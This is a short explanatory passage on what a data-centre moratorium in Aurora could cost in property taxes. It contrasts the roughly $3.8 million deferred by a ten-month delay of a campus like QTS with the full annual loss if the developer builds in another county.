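Aurora's loss depends mainly on whether developers wait or leave. If the moratorium delayed a campus with the same $4.55 million property tax bill as QTS by ten months, it would put off about $3.8 million in taxes, shared among the city, schools and other local governments. If the developer built in another county instead, those governments would lose the full amount every year.
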